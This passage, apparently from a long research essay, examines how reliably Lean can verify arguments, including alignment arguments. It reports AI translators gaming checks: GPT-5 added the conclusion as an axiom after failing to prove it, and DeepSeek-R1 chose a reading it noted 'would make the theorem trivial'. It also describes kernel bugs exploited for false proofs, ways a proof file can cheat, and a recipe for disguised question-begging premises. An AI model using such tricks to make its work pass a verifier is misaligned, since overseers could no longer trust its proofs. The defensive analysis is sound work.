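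GPT-5 ignored the instruction and added axioms in 107 of 909 runs. Kim and colleagues analyzed 105 of these cases. In 59, the new axiom was the conclusion itself. In 17 it was common knowledge missing from the premises, in 13 it was made up, and in 12 it created a contradiction. On problems where GPT-5 added axioms in only some runs, those runs took more proof attempts than the others, which suggests that GPT-5 added axioms after failing to prove the conclusion without them.

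DeepSeek-R1 changed the locked text in only two cases. Its errors came earlier, in the translation, so comparing the two stages cannot reveal them.

Both patterns appear in Case 177. One premise is that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the conclusion is that it won the most medals in the last Summer Olympics. Connecting them requires a rule, unstated in the English, that whoever won the most medals in the host city won the most at the event.

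GPT-5 represented the place and the event separately, writing the premise as `WonMostMedalsInLocation US Tokyo` and the conclusion as `WonMostMedalsInEvent US LastOlympics`. This translation was faithful, but the conclusion could not be proved from it. In the second stage, GPT-5 added the conclusion itself as an axiom instead of adding the missing rule. It then still answered "Uncertain" and described the axiom as illegitimate.

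DeepSeek-R1 wrote both the premise and the conclusion as `wonMostMedals US lastOlympic`. In its reasoning trace, the model wrote that reading the premise this way "would make the theorem trivial", and it chose that reading. The proof compiled, the axioms stayed the same between stages, the answer, "True", matched the answer key, and the judge model did not flag a problem. But the formal text omitted the one step a reader might question, from medals won in Tokyo to medals won at the latest Games. Tokyo also hosted the Summer Games in 1964, so a claim about medals won there need not be about the latest Games.

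For a reviewer of alignment research, DeepSeek-R1's error is the more worrying of the two, because the other error, an added axiom, at least appears in the file. If an argument moves from "the model passes our honesty tests" to "the model is honest", and the translator uses a single predicate, Honest, for both, the formal proof is correct but omits the argument's most doubtful step.

### Translators that repair mistakes

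A verifier is useful only if the flaws in an argument survive translation. Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *FaithformBench*. They took 12,784 steps from correct mathematical solutions and used a language model to make each one invalid. Eight AI systems translated the original and altered steps, and an automated prover tried to prove or refute each translation. A faithful translation of an invalid step should be false, but many were true because the translator had silently corrected the step.

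One altered step concerned a number x for which 3ˣ = 5. The translator Kimina treated x as a real number in the original version but as a whole number in the altered one. No whole number satisfies the equation, so every conclusion follows from assuming that x does, and the invalid step became provable.

The four systems trained specifically for translation often made such corrections, while four general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2, made far fewer. Goedel, one of the specialized systems, did best on valid steps but was generally the worst on invalid ones. Cornish and colleagues suspect that the corrections are a side effect of training translators to produce correct Lean proofs.

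*LeanSide* (2026) reports the same pattern in proofs by students. Its system formalizes a student's proof one step at a time and revises the Lean code until it compiles. Experts judged that 18 of 1,038 correct steps (2%) were formalized unfaithfully, compared with 22 of 117 incorrect steps (19%). In 12 cases the student had made a small error, such as leaving out a transpose, so that the dimensions of two multiplied matrices did not match. Such a product does not compile in Lean, so the revision loop corrected the student's mistake. Over 96% of all steps were formalized faithfully, but that figure mostly reflects the correct steps, while a verifier's purpose is to find the incorrect ones.

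### Textbook theorems and newer models

In *Beyond Compilation* (2026), Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues measured how far the compilation rate overstates faithfulness. They asked AI systems to translate 227 statements from four university textbooks into Lean, without proving them. They accepted a translation if it compiled and two judge models from different companies, GPT-5.2 and Gemini-2.5-Pro, each gave it at least 9 out of 10 for faithfulness. Their own agent ran on GPT-5.2 and could search Lean's main library, Mathlib, and read compiler errors. Of its 227 translations, 198 (87.2%) compiled, but only 131 (57.7%) were accepted.

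Human audits show that most of this gap is real. Three reviewers who could not see the judges' grades read all 67 translations that compiled but failed the criterion. By majority, they confirmed 54 as errors and judged 13 faithful. A separate expert read 70 accepted translations and confirmed 67 as faithful. If those 70 are representative, about 61% of the agent's translations were faithful, slightly more than the share that met the criterion.

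Some of the errors are hard to see. One textbook statement says that a nonempty set of square matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. The agent's translation matches the original almost word for word, but it is false because Mathlib defines the inverse of a matrix that has no inverse as zero. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets every formal condition without containing the identity. Gemini gave this translation 10 out of 10, and so did one of the three human reviewers.

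Compiler feedback both helped and hurt. When Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 the compiler's error messages and no other tool, the number of translations that compiled rose from 54 to 203. Of these, the number that met the criterion rose from 45 to 127, but the number that failed it rose from 9 to 76. Among runs with feedback, 83% of those that took one or two steps met the criterion, compared with 12% of those that took 19 or more.

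Newer models do much better. In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues gave the same statements to GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, without tools and with one attempt each. Their translations compiled 94% and 96% of the time, respectively. GPT-5.2, this time the only judge, accepted 83% of the translations from each model, compared with 21% of its own one-attempt translations. It rejected 54 that had compiled. Claude Opus 5.5 and then GPT-6.1 Sol reviewed these rejections and classified only 4 as translation errors, attributing the other 50 to the judge, to defects in the textbook statements, or to both. In nine pairs where GPT-5.2 had accepted one model's translation and rejected the other's, Lean proved the two equivalent. The two translations in one pair were identical, but GPT-5.2 had graded one 10 and the other 2.

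Better translators make a judge's rejections less informative. Let e be the share of compiled translations that are unfaithful, m the share of unfaithful ones that the judge accepts by mistake, and f the share of faithful ones that it rejects by mistake. The fraction of its rejections that are real errors is then

e(1 − m) / (e(1 − m) + (1 − e)f).

Suppose the judge accepts 10% of wrong translations and rejects 10% of correct ones. If 30% of all translations are wrong, 79% of the ones it rejects are actually wrong. If 1% are wrong, the figure falls to 8%, so anyone who checks a rejected translation will usually find no error.

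Translation errors in textbook mathematics have gone from common to apparently rare in about a year. The textbooks are public, so the newer models may have seen the statements in training. Nobody audited the newer models' translations that GPT-5.2 accepted, and the review of the rejections misses about one error in six when tested against human labels. Three textbook statements were also false as printed. Opus 5.5 silently added the conditions that made them true, while GPT-6 Astra translated them literally. A mathematician may welcome the correction, but a verifier needs the literal translation to find the flaw.

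Longer and more advanced material has been harder to translate. *SHADOWBENCH* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) contains 178 problems from postgraduate to research level. Each has an expert-reviewed formal version of the theorem and a set of consequences that together are equivalent to it. A translation passes if it implies every consequence and the consequences together imply it. This test agreed with human experts 98.8% of the time. The best system, an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8, produced code that compiled for 61.8% of the problems and passed the test for 11.2%.

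On a set of shorter undergraduate statements, the gap between compiling and passing averaged only 2.1 points. The difference is partly due to length and partly due to the reference solutions, which contain 4.5 supporting declarations on average for the harder problems and none for the undergraduate set. Models released since have probably narrowed the gap. On a different research-level collection, Jana and colleagues raised the share of theorems that the coding agent Claude Code formalized correctly from 42% to 80% by adding their own system. They also cite an expert review of Claude's formalization work that found its local proof repair strong and its definitions poor.

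### Why conceptual arguments are harder to translate

Someone translating a mathematical argument rarely has to define much, because Mathlib already contains terms like "group", "continuous" and "compact", and many mathematicians have used and corrected those definitions. A reviewer mostly has to check that the translation uses the right library terms in the right places. Conceptual arguments have no comparable library for terms like "goal", "deceives" or "would accept correction". Each author invents predicates for them, as in the switch-off example, and these differ from one author to the next.

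Checks that compare one translation with another are unavailable when translators invent their own predicates. If two translations of a theorem use Mathlib's vocabulary, Lean can try to prove them equivalent. Zhang and colleagues did this for 183 pairs of accepted translations and established equivalence for 113. But if one translator writes PrefersOn and another writes AvoidsShutdown, Lean cannot relate them until somebody adds an axiom connecting the two, and checking that axiom again requires judging whether the formal text matches the original argument. Kim and colleagues likewise note, about their logic problems, that methods that compare a translation with a reference text do not apply when the model creates its own predicates. The test by Han and colleagues also needs an expert-approved formal statement.

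Invented predicates also weaken the protection that Lean's types give. Lean rejects a product of matrices with the wrong sizes because the sizes are part of their types, but the predicates in an informal argument usually all have the same type. In the switch-off file, an author could accidentally swap PrefersOn and CanAct in one premise, and the statement would still compile. Translating "a design by Max" as a design that Max adores is the same kind of error.

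The original English may not have one definite meaning. Even in the textbooks, Zhang and colleagues flagged 18 of 227 statements as false, undefined or missing context. *LeanSide* found that when students wrote vague steps, the system sometimes turned them into stronger claims than the students had meant. A sentence such as "capable systems will tend to resist modification" can mean that all of them will, that most will, or that each is more likely to than a weaker system. "Tend to" has no standard formal translation, so the translator must choose a meaning. In one of Kim and colleagues' problems, a premise began "Someone either advertises cleverly or offers discounts". The same model translated it as a claim about at least one person in one run and about everyone in another.

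None of these studies measured translation on alignment arguments. Kim and colleagues' problems are the closest in form because they also use invented predicates, but they are short puzzles with an answer key. Recent models' success on textbook theorems shows that they can keep track of quantifiers and conditions, but it is weaker evidence that they would pick the right predicate for a concept people still argue over.

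### Safeguards and the errors they miss

Freezing the formal text works well against additions if software enforces it. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, the freeze was only an instruction in a prompt. A verifier could instead insert the proof into a stored copy of the file and reject any new axiom. It would also have to protect the theorem statement, which GPT-5 replaced with its negation in 26 cases. All 59 cases of assuming the conclusion would then fail. DeepSeek-R1's version of Case 177 would still pass, because its error was already in the formal text before the freeze.

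Another test is to try to prove both the claim and its negation. If both proofs succeed from the same frozen axioms, the axioms contradict each other. If they succeed in separate runs, each with its own translation, either the translations differ or the source is faulty. Kim and colleagues found several faulty sources this way, including a puzzle in which James both works in the lab and does not. But the test misses most unfaithful translations, because they are consistent and support only one of the two answers. In Case 177, for example, the conclusion follows from DeepSeek-R1's single formula, but its negation does not.

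Cornish and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a translator turns every valid step into 0 = 0 and every invalid step into 0 = 1, and so gets a perfect score on their test while discarding the content. Their method of planting errors could still be useful for alignment arguments, since it needs no reference text. A developer could delete a premise that the argument depends on, have the same system translate the damaged version, and check whether the proof still succeeds. If it does, the translator is supplying what is missing from the text.

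Another method is to have a second model translate the formal text back into English so that it can be compared with the original. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) warn in *FormalRx* that translating back can hide an error made in the first translation. For example, the matrix statement, translated back, would again say that a set closed under products and inverses contains the identity, because the fault lies in what Lean means by "inverse". Invented predicates make this worse, since the second model has little to go on except their names. If an author names a predicate Honest and defines it as scoring well on a benchmark, the translation may simply say "honest".

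Judge models can compare the formal text with the English directly. Adding a second judge from a different company to catch more errors made little difference in Zhang and colleagues' study, where Gemini-2.5-Pro rejected only 17 of the 1,326 translations that GPT-5.2 accepted. They caution that agreement between judges is weak confirmation, because different language models make correlated errors. Giving GPT-5.2 the relevant Mathlib definitions did not help it recognize faithful translations either; it accepted the same 8 of 16 with and without them.

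Model judges were unreliable on Han and colleagues' harder problems. A panel of three models from different companies cast nine votes on each translation. Experts agreed with only about 24% of the panel's acceptances, and the panel accepted only 9% of the translations that experts considered correct. In the textbook study, by contrast, people confirmed 96% of acceptances, which suggests that judges are reliable on short statements in familiar vocabulary. An alignment argument may be short, but it uses its own vocabulary, so judges may be less reliable on it.

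Wang and colleagues trained a small model to give more specific feedback than a grade. It sorts errors into 28 categories, points to the faulty code and proposes a correction. It located the error in 75% of test cases. This could show a reviewer where to look, but the training examples are all mathematical, and many of the categories, such as errors in exponents or in the range of a sum, don't apply to an argument about an AI system's goals.

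People can also read the formal text themselves. Lean Compass, a program in Lean Atlas, shortens the reading by leaving out items that only a proof uses. Yanahama and Sannai argue that if every remaining item is correct, and Lean's libraries are too, then the chosen theorem means what it should. In one project on Fermat's Last Theorem, the program left out between 30% and 97% of the items, depending on the theorem.

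That guarantee is limited. Lean Compass treats Mathlib as trusted, so it would not list the definition of a matrix inverse for review, although that definition made the matrix statement false. Reviewers also misjudge what they read. In an audit of another system's translations by Zhang and colleagues, pairs of human reviewers agreed on 76% to 91% of cases, and Lean later showed that at least three translations accepted by a majority of reviewers across the audits were unfaithful. In Case 177, Lean Compass would show the reviewer DeepSeek-R1's axiom, because it always keeps axioms, but the reviewer would still have to notice that the premise no longer mentions Tokyo.

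## How far the proof checker itself can be trusted

A faithful translation is of little use if Lean accepts an invalid proof. During 2026, people working with AI systems found several ways to make Lean's kernel accept false statements.

### Why so much depends on the kernel

Paulson (2025), in *50 years of proof assistants*, describes the small kernel of Edinburgh LCF, a proof assistant from the 1970s. Other parts of the system could create a theorem only by calling the kernel to apply a rule of inference to axioms or existing theorems. Anyone who doubted the system therefore had to inspect only a small amount of code.

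A mistake in the kernel can be disastrous if it lets someone prove a contradiction, because any statement can be proved from a contradiction. Suppose the kernel accepts both a statement P and its negation. "P or Q" follows from P for any statement Q, and since the kernel also accepts that P is false, Q must be true. Q could be "training method M makes models honest", or the opposite. A reader can find contradictory premises in the file, but a flawed kernel can allow a contradiction to be proved without any premises, and the list of axioms may then look normal.

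A flaw in the proof checker undermines only the proofs that use it. If someone exploits a flaw in Lean to prove that 0 = 1, the narrowed version of the switch-off argument is still valid.

Lean's logic could also be at fault, rather than the program that implements it, but this is much less likely. Lean's logic was already known to be consistent exactly if a certain set theory is. That theory consists of the standard axioms of mathematics plus the assumption that infinitely many "inaccessible cardinals", a kind of enormous infinite number, exist. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) shows that Lean and this set theory also prove the same statements about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers. A contradiction in Lean's logic would therefore be a major discovery in set theory. All the flaws described below are ordinary programming mistakes.

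### The flaws of 2026

On July 22, Lean's developers fixed a kernel flaw that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the release notes, *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)*, a malicious program could use the flaw to make the kernel accept any statement. The program had to run in the same process as the kernel, where it already had more direct ways to bypass its checks.

Three days later, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that he had produced with AI assistance. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will always reach 1. Kumar's file contained no `sorry`, and it was accepted by both Lean and a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker by Chris Bailey.

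The proof was invalid. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, by Lean's chief architect (de Moura, 2026), gives the history. On July 28, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the file to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it, and the developers had a fix an hour later. The file had passed because of two unrelated mistakes. Lean's kernel lacked a check that nanoda performed, and the old version of nanoda lacked a different check. Nanoda's mistake had been public and fixed for about a week. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the report of nanoda's mistake.

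Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then helped Lean's developers search the kernel with an AI system specialized in cybersecurity, and they found more mistakes. The notes for the August release, *Lean 4.33.0 (2026-08-10)*, list five flaws that could make Lean accept a false statement, including the two from July, and a possible sixth. Two of the five also affected comparator, Lean's tool for checking proofs from untrusted authors, unless the user ran an external checker such as nanoda as well.

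Other proof assistants have had similar problems. Claude Opus 4.6 helped uncover bugs in Rocq's kernel in 2026. In January of that year, Agda's bug tracker had 9 open and 74 closed reports of proved contradictions. Paulson (2026) acknowledges in *Why is it all in the kernel?* that Isabelle has had such bugs too.

A case from September involved compiled code rather than the kernel. To save time, a Lean proof can settle a calculation by running compiled code and trusting the answer. In *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, the security company Trail of Bits reports a calculation on text for which the compiled code and Lean's logical definition gave different answers. The company's researchers, who were using GPT-5.6 to try out a code-review method, used the disagreement to derive a contradiction, and from that a very short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem. Lean's editor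 displayed its usual blue check marks beside the proof, but the list of axioms had an extra entry for the compiled calculation. Lean's developers merged a first fix about three hours after the report and removed the remaining disagreement within five days.

### Honest mistakes and deliberate cheating

Proof assistants have mostly served people who wanted a valid proof. Lean's manual distinguishes such "honest" work from "malicious" work, which tries to mislead the user or exploit bugs. As a precaution, it puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious category. This does not imply that AI systems usually cheat.

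An author who wants to cheat can exploit more than kernel bugs. Lean files can run arbitrary code on the reader's computer while they compile. They can also redefine notation, so that the theorem on the screen is not the one Lean proved. ACL2, another proof assistant, lets users mark code as trusted, and a user who abuses this can get it to accept that 1 + 1 = 3. One view is that formal proof is therefore not robust against an adversary, and that a proof assistant's acceptance does not guarantee that an AI system's work is reliable.

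The usual reply is that the weaknesses are real but not fundamental. On this view, proof assistants are already closer to withstanding an adversary than other systems that could score an AI's work, and their developers could harden them if they made it a priority. Events since then support both the concern and the reply. Lean's kernel had more holes than its users knew of, but Lean's developers quickly closed the reported ones and then built much stronger checks.

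*Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?* gives the terms of a $256 bet between two specialists, Max and Thomas. Max wins if, within a year, someone posts a flawed AI-generated proof that passes comparator and at least two experienced Lean programmers discuss it for 48 hours or more before anyone finds the flaw. Either a bug in Lean or a subtly wrong theorem statement would count.

Max and Thomas both expect AI systems to find more bugs and use them to cheat. Max thinks the cheating will become subtle enough to get past a cursory expert review. Thomas, who reviews Lean code for a living, thinks the community would catch it. Code that changes how Lean reads a file has to call a few distinctive functions, which are often easy to find with a text search. Cheats also tend to break easily. For instance, the faulty definition in the Collatz file produces an error when someone writes it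 out as ordinary Lean source. Thomas worries most about huge files, since a language model can easily produce 100 million lines. He expects cheats in small files to be easy to detect.

### Defenses

The easiest defense is to list the axioms a proof uses. If the argument's premises are stated as hypotheses of the theorem, the list should contain at most Lean's three standard axioms. Any other axiom indicates an unfinished proof, an added assumption or a compiled calculation. This check would have stopped the September "proof". It does not protect against a kernel bug or code that tampers with Lean itself.

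To guard against tampering, the final check should run in a separate process that the submitted code cannot reach, as it does in Comparator. Someone the developers trust writes a "challenge" file with the definitions and the theorem statement, and leaves the proof blank. The AI system submits a second file with the proof. Comparator compiles the submission in a sandbox, exports the result as plain data and checks that data outside the sandbox. It confirms that the statement and every definition behind it match the challenge exactly, that the proof uses only permitted axioms and that the chosen kernels accept it. Kim and colleagues only used a prompt to request that the statement and definitions stay frozen, while Comparator enforces this in software.

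Some people suggested that Lean should instead restrict the programming features through which the Collatz file reached the kernel. De Moura rejects this because an attacker could bypass those features by writing Lean's compiled files directly or altering the computer's memory, so the kernel has to reject a bad proof however it arrives.

The remaining defense is to use several kernels. Since October 2026, a single command has been able to recheck a project with the official kernel and four others, according to de Moura's *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*.

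| Kernel | Language | Relation to the others |
|---|---|---|
| Official kernel | C++ | The kernel Lean uses by default |
| nanoda | Rust | Written independently |
| lean4lean | Lean | Follows the official kernel closely; verification unfinished |
| con-leche | Lean | Comes with a proof that it is consistent |
| con-ron | Rust | Translated from con-leche, with a proof that it follows the same algorithm |

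Additional kernels help only to the extent that their bugs differ. Lean4lean had the same flaw as the official kernel in July because its developers had copied that part of the design. Nanoda did not have that flaw, but the Collatz file still got past an old version of it. An accidental error is unlikely to trigger a different bug in each of two kernels, but an author looking for bugs can combine them deliberately. Two kernels therefore protect less against cheating than against accidents.

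Paulson doubts that rechecking is worthwhile. It requires Lean to store every proof in full, which takes a lot of memory, and at the end of July he knew of no case where an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. Two days later, de Moura reported that nanoda caught all the additional bugs found with OpenAI's help. These bugs came from a deliberate search, not from proofs that anyone relied on, but they are the kind of case Paulson had not known of.

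Paulson would prefer a simpler kernel. Lean's kernel has built-in rules for complicated kinds of definitions, and the July bug was in one of those rules. In systems based on simpler logics, such as HOL Light and HOL4, users derive these definitions from a few basic principles, so a mistake in the derivation cannot cause a contradiction. He calls Candle, a formally verified version of HOL Light, the "ultimate" choice for anyone mainly concerned with soundness.

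Con-leche is a kernel with a proof of its own consistency. Claude wrote both the kernel and the proof, under close supervision by Joachim Breitner, one of Lean's developers. The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts is true in a model built from sets, provided that the underlying set theory is consistent. This rules out programming mistakes in the kernel's own code, but not in the compiler or the software that runs the compiled program, which is why Breitner also produced con-ron in a different language. The consistency proof was checked by the official kernel, which is somewhat circular, but a bug in the official kernel would matter only if this proof depended on it.

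### The risk for short arguments

Conceptual arguments about alignment usually need only a small part of Lean. The switch-off argument uses "every", "and" and "if … then", and no complicated definitions. De Moura says that the July bug, and those found afterward with OpenAI's help, can be reached only through metaprogramming, code that manipulates Lean from inside a file. A developer could refuse any submission that contains such code and compile the remaining plain text on a clean machine. A person can confirm by eye that a thirty-line file contains nothing else.

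Simple arguments can also be checked without Lean. In the narrowed switch-off argument, each statement concerns one system at a time, so any countermodel would contain a single system that satisfies both premises and violates the conclusion. This means we only need to check the sixteen ways of assigning true or false to the four predicates. The conclusion is violated only if HasGoal and CanAct are true and StaysOn is false. But P1 then makes PrefersOn true, and P2 makes StaysOn true, which is a contradiction. A short program, or a reader working by hand, can confirm that none of the sixteen assignments gives a countermodel.

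This shortcut fails for arguments about relations between systems, such as one system overseeing another, but many other tools can handle those. A developer could check the same premises and conclusion in Isabelle, HOL Light and an automatic prover for first-order logic. These programs share little code with Lean, and they do not all use the same logic. *Proofs Without Nominals* did this on a small scale with Lean and Isabelle. The formulas must mean the same thing in every version, but this is easy to check for half a dozen short formulas.

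This option is not available for large mathematical projects. Anthropic's formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem runs to 13 million lines. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a mathematician describes running out of memory while trying to compile it and having to borrow a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory from Anthropic. De Moura says the present method of rechecking with external kernels cannot handle the largest projects, one of which exceeds 50 million lines.

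For short arguments, the checker is therefore probably the most reliable part of the pipeline. A cheat would have to get past several unrelated programs and a reader who can see the whole file. Proving the wrong statement would be much easier than fooling the checker, and it can happen without cheating. By Xena's count, the Lean code for about 38 of 290 theorems in a recent OpenAI release does not state the paper's main result.

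The advantage shrinks as arguments need more mathematics. If an author replaces "every system with a goal" with "most systems with a goal", the formal text needs a definition of proportion or probability. The author will probably take it from Mathlib, and a developer who wants to check the argument again in Isabelle must then match definitions across two large libraries as well as matching the premises.

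## Valid arguments with false or question-begging premises

Suppose a developer asks whether model S is honest, and an AI system replies with this argument: "The developers trained S on text. If the developers trained S on text, then S is honest. Therefore S is honest." Nobody will dispute that the developers trained S on text, and the conclusion follows. In Lean, the argument takes one line:

```lean
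theorem cheap {P C : Prop} (h1 : P) (h2 : P → C) : C := h2 h1
```

P and C can be any statements. Someone who wants the opposite conclusion can keep the same P and put "S is not honest" for C, and the kernel will also accept that proof. Every conclusion therefore has a valid argument that starts from a premise everyone grants, so validity alone is no evidence that a conclusion is true. The remaining dispute is over whether "if P then C" is true. In Lean, this statement is false only when P is true and C is false, so if P is true, the statement is true exactly when C is.

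Adding steps does not remove the problem. An author can put twenty steps between P and C (if P then A, if A then B, and so on), but if P is true and C is false, at least one step is false. A reader may find twenty small claims easier to judge than one large one, or may miss a false one among them.

Few authors would submit an argument as crude as the one about S. The premises of a more careful argument may still be false, have exceptions, contradict one another, describe things that do not exist, or restate the conclusion. Software can test for some of these faults, and researchers have tried several of the tests on a medieval proof of God's existence.

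### Anselm's argument

In about 1078, Anselm of Canterbury argued for the existence of "that than which nothing greater can be conceived". He reasoned that we can conceive of such a thing. If it existed only in the mind, we could conceive of something greater, namely the same thing existing in reality. But we can't conceive of anything greater than it, so it must exist in reality, and Anselm identified it with God. Bertrand Russell remarked that it is easier to feel that the argument must be wrong than to find the mistake.

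In *The Ontological Argument in PVS* (2013), the computer scientist John Rushby formalized the argument in PVS, a proof assistant that engineers mostly use to check hardware and software designs. PVS proved the conclusion from his premises in ten routine steps, so any fault must be in the premises or the translation into PVS.

The philosophers Paul Oppenheimer and Edward Zalta had published a formal version in 1991 with three premises:

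- **Comparability:** of any two different things, at least one is greater than the other.
- **Conceivability:** there is a conceivable thing such that nothing conceivable is greater.
- **Greatness:** if that thing does not exist in reality, something conceivable is greater than it.

Comparability ensures that only one thing can be the greatest, so that Anselm may speak of "the" greatest thing.

### False premises and premises with exceptions

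No program can tell in general whether a premise about the world is false, but it can derive consequences that a reader may recognize as absurd. In his 2013 version, Rushby replaced the greatness premise with a stronger one, that anything that exists in reality is greater than anything that does not. As Rushby reports in *A Mechanically Assisted Examination of Vacuity and Question Begging* (2020), Douglas Walton had objected to this premise decades earlier. The premise seems to imply that a speck of dust is greater than Paul Bunyan, the giant lumberjack of American folklore.

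That objection combines the premise with two known facts, that dust exists and Bunyan does not. The same method could work against P3 in the switch-off argument, the premise that every system with a goal can stop people from switching it off. If the file also states that a certain chess program has a goal and cannot affect its power supply, Lean can derive a contradiction. Developers could keep a list of accepted facts and test each new premise against it. This would catch only premises that conflict with the list, and a premise about systems that nobody has built yet will rarely conflict with it.

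Other premises are true in the cases someone has examined and false elsewhere. Suppose an argument concludes that model S is honest because method M makes every model honest, but the evidence for M comes from five small models. A reviewer can restrict the premise to those five and recheck the proof in Lean, which will report that one step is now unproved, namely that S is one of the five. This shows the reviewer exactly where the argument goes beyond its evidence. The reviewer still has to judge, without Lean, whether S is similar enough to the small models for M to work on it too.

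A premise can also be plausible on one reading of its terms and false on another. Anselm's contemporary Gaunilo used the same reasoning to "prove" that the most perfect island exists. Rushby replies that for islands, the premise that there is a greatest thing is false, because one more palm tree would always improve an island. The formulas are the same whether they are about islands or God, so this difference does not appear in them.

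### Premises that contradict one another

Any statement follows from contradictory premises, so reviewers need to know that an argument's premises can all be true together. One way to show this is to describe a situation in which they are all true, which logicians call a model of the premises.

Rushby built a model out of whole numbers. The "beings" are 0, 1, 2 and so on, "greater than" means "smaller than", and the numbers below 4 "really exist". The greatest being is then 0. PVS required him to prove that each premise is true under this reading, which shows that the premises do not conflict. Oppenheimer and Zalta used the program Mace4 to search for models automatically. Such checks matter even for the work of famous logicians. *Computer Science and Metaphysics* (2019) describes an inconsistency in Kurt Gödel's premises for an ontological argument, which a small change by Dana Scott removes.

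A model shows only that the premises could all be true together. P1, P2 and P3 all hold in a world with one system that has a goal, prefers to stay on, can resist its operators and stays on, but P3 is false in the actual world. Many arguments are also certain to have a model. If every premise has the form "every F is a G" and none contains a negation, they are all true in a world where every predicate is true of everything.

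A failed search for a model also doesn't settle whether the premises are consistent. Suppose the premises are that every system has a more capable successor, that no system is more capable than itself, and that "more capable" is transitive. These premises are consistent, but they can all be true only if there are infinitely many systems, so a finite search like Nitpick's will never find a model of them.

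Models can also show that premises are weaker than they sound. Günther Eder and Esther Ramharter formalized Anselm's argument without the comparability premise. Rushby found a model of their premises in which nothing is greater than anything else, so every being counts as one "than which there is no greater", which Anselm surely did not mean. Similarly, a program looking for a model of "every system has an overseer" might return one in which a system oversees itself. A reviewer can then ask the author to rule that out.

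### Conditions that nothing meets

The premise "every system that passes a complete audit is safe" is true if no system ever passes one. In standard logic, as in PVS and Lean, a claim about every member of an empty group is true. The premise "every system that passes a complete audit is dangerous" would then be true too.

The problem is harder to see when the conditions conflict only through their definitions. Suppose a premise covers systems that are more capable than their overseers but whose steps the overseers can all verify. If the file defines "more capable" so that the overseers cannot verify some of the steps, no system can meet both conditions. The premise then follows from the definitions alone, whatever property it assigns to such systems.

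To test for this, a reviewer can use a prover to try to show that nothing meets the conditions, or use a model finder to search for a case where something does. PVS automates part of this test. When an author writes "the greatest being", PVS requires a proof that there is exactly one. Rushby illustrates the danger with "the present King of France". Ordinary logic allows the step from "X is identical to X" to "something is identical to X", so anyone who treats the phrase as a name can prove that there is such a king.

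To apply the premise to S, the author must also claim that S meets the conditions. This is another claim about the world, and showing that something *could* meet the conditions does not establish it.

### Leaving premises out

Reviewers can also delete one premise at a time and see whether the proof still works. If it does, the argument does not need that premise. Sometimes this test is unnecessary because the prover has already found a proof that uses only some of the premises.

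Oppenheimer and Zalta gave their version of Anselm's argument to the automatic prover Prover9. The result led them to a valid argument with one premise instead of three, which they reported in *A Computationally-Discovered Simplification of the Ontological Argument* (2011). According to Vestrucci's *Artificial Intelligence and in God’s Existence* (2022), Prover9 used neither comparability nor conceivability, so the conclusion depended entirely on the greatness premise. Oppenheimer and Zalta concluded that this premise was questionable and that, without independent support for it, the simplified argument did not demonstrate that God exists.

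Part of the simplification came from a translation error. Prover9 has no expression for "the greatest thing", so Oppenheimer and Zalta built a substitute. In *A Computational Implementation of the Ontological Argument (Corrected)* (2017), they explain that they had used the same formula to say that something is the greatest thing and that such a thing exists. They had also introduced a name for God, and in Prover9 every name must refer to something. Their notation therefore already included what the conceivability premise was supposed to supply. With a better translation, the proof required all three premises. They still regard the one-premise argument as valid and interesting, but it is not the proof that Prover9 found.

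An unneeded premise may therefore be a sign that the argument was mistranslated, especially if the author thought the premise essential. But an author can hide an unneeded premise from this test, even by accident, by joining it to a needed one with "and", because the proof then fails without the combined premise. Two premises may also be interchangeable, so that the proof works if either is removed but fails if both are. And a premise may be necessary to the proof but false, as P3 is in the switch-off argument.

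### Rushby's test for begging the question

An argument begs the question when it assumes what it is supposed to prove. GPT-5 did so openly when it added conclusions as axioms in the translation experiments, and a simple comparison of formulas can catch that. Rushby proposed a test for less obvious cases. Let C be the conclusion, Q the premise under suspicion and P the other premises. Q begs the question in his strict sense if Q and C are equivalent given P:

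P ⊢ C ↔ Q

The symbol ⊢ means "proves". In a valid argument, C already follows from P and Q, so the prover only has to check whether Q also follows from P and C. Rushby includes the other premises, P, because he thinks readers should judge Q after they have accepted the rest, and that the other premises would otherwise have no purpose.

In Rushby's version of Oppenheimer and Zalta's argument, the greatness premise is that for any being that does not exist in reality, there is a greater one. If the greatest being did not exist in reality, then by this premise there would be a being greater than it, which is impossible. So the greatest being exists in reality.

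The conclusion also implies the greatness premise. If g exists in reality and x is any being that does not, then x and g are different, so by comparability one is greater than the other. Nothing is greater than g, so g is greater than x. Every being that does not exist in reality therefore has a being greater than it, which is the greatness premise. The premise and the conclusion are thus equivalent, which Rushby credits Paweł Garbacz with noticing in 2012.

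This is hard to see from the wording, but the greatness premise is logically equivalent to "if nothing is greater than a being, that being exists in reality". The formalization defines God as a being than which nothing is greater, so the premise amounts to "if a being is God, it exists in reality".

Rushby gives a recipe for constructing arguments of this kind, though he does not suggest that the authors he studied followed it. An AI system could apply it to S by starting with an accepted fact, that the developers trained S with method M, and the desired conclusion, that S is honest. To connect them, it would need the premise that M makes every system honest. It would then replace "honest" with a definition, such as "never asserts what it believes to be false", and reword the premise as "No developer has used M on a system that asserts what it believes to be false." In the proof, this premise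 serves as the claim that every system trained with M is honest, although it sounds like a report about what developers have done.

Rushby also checks whether a proof needs a given definition. After rewriting the greatness premise in terms of God, he ran PVS without the definition of God, and it still proved the conclusion. The same proof would work for Gaunilo's island or anything else. The proof in the argument about S doesn't need the definition of honesty either, so a careful definition would make the argument look better without supporting its conclusion.

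### Premises that escape the strict test

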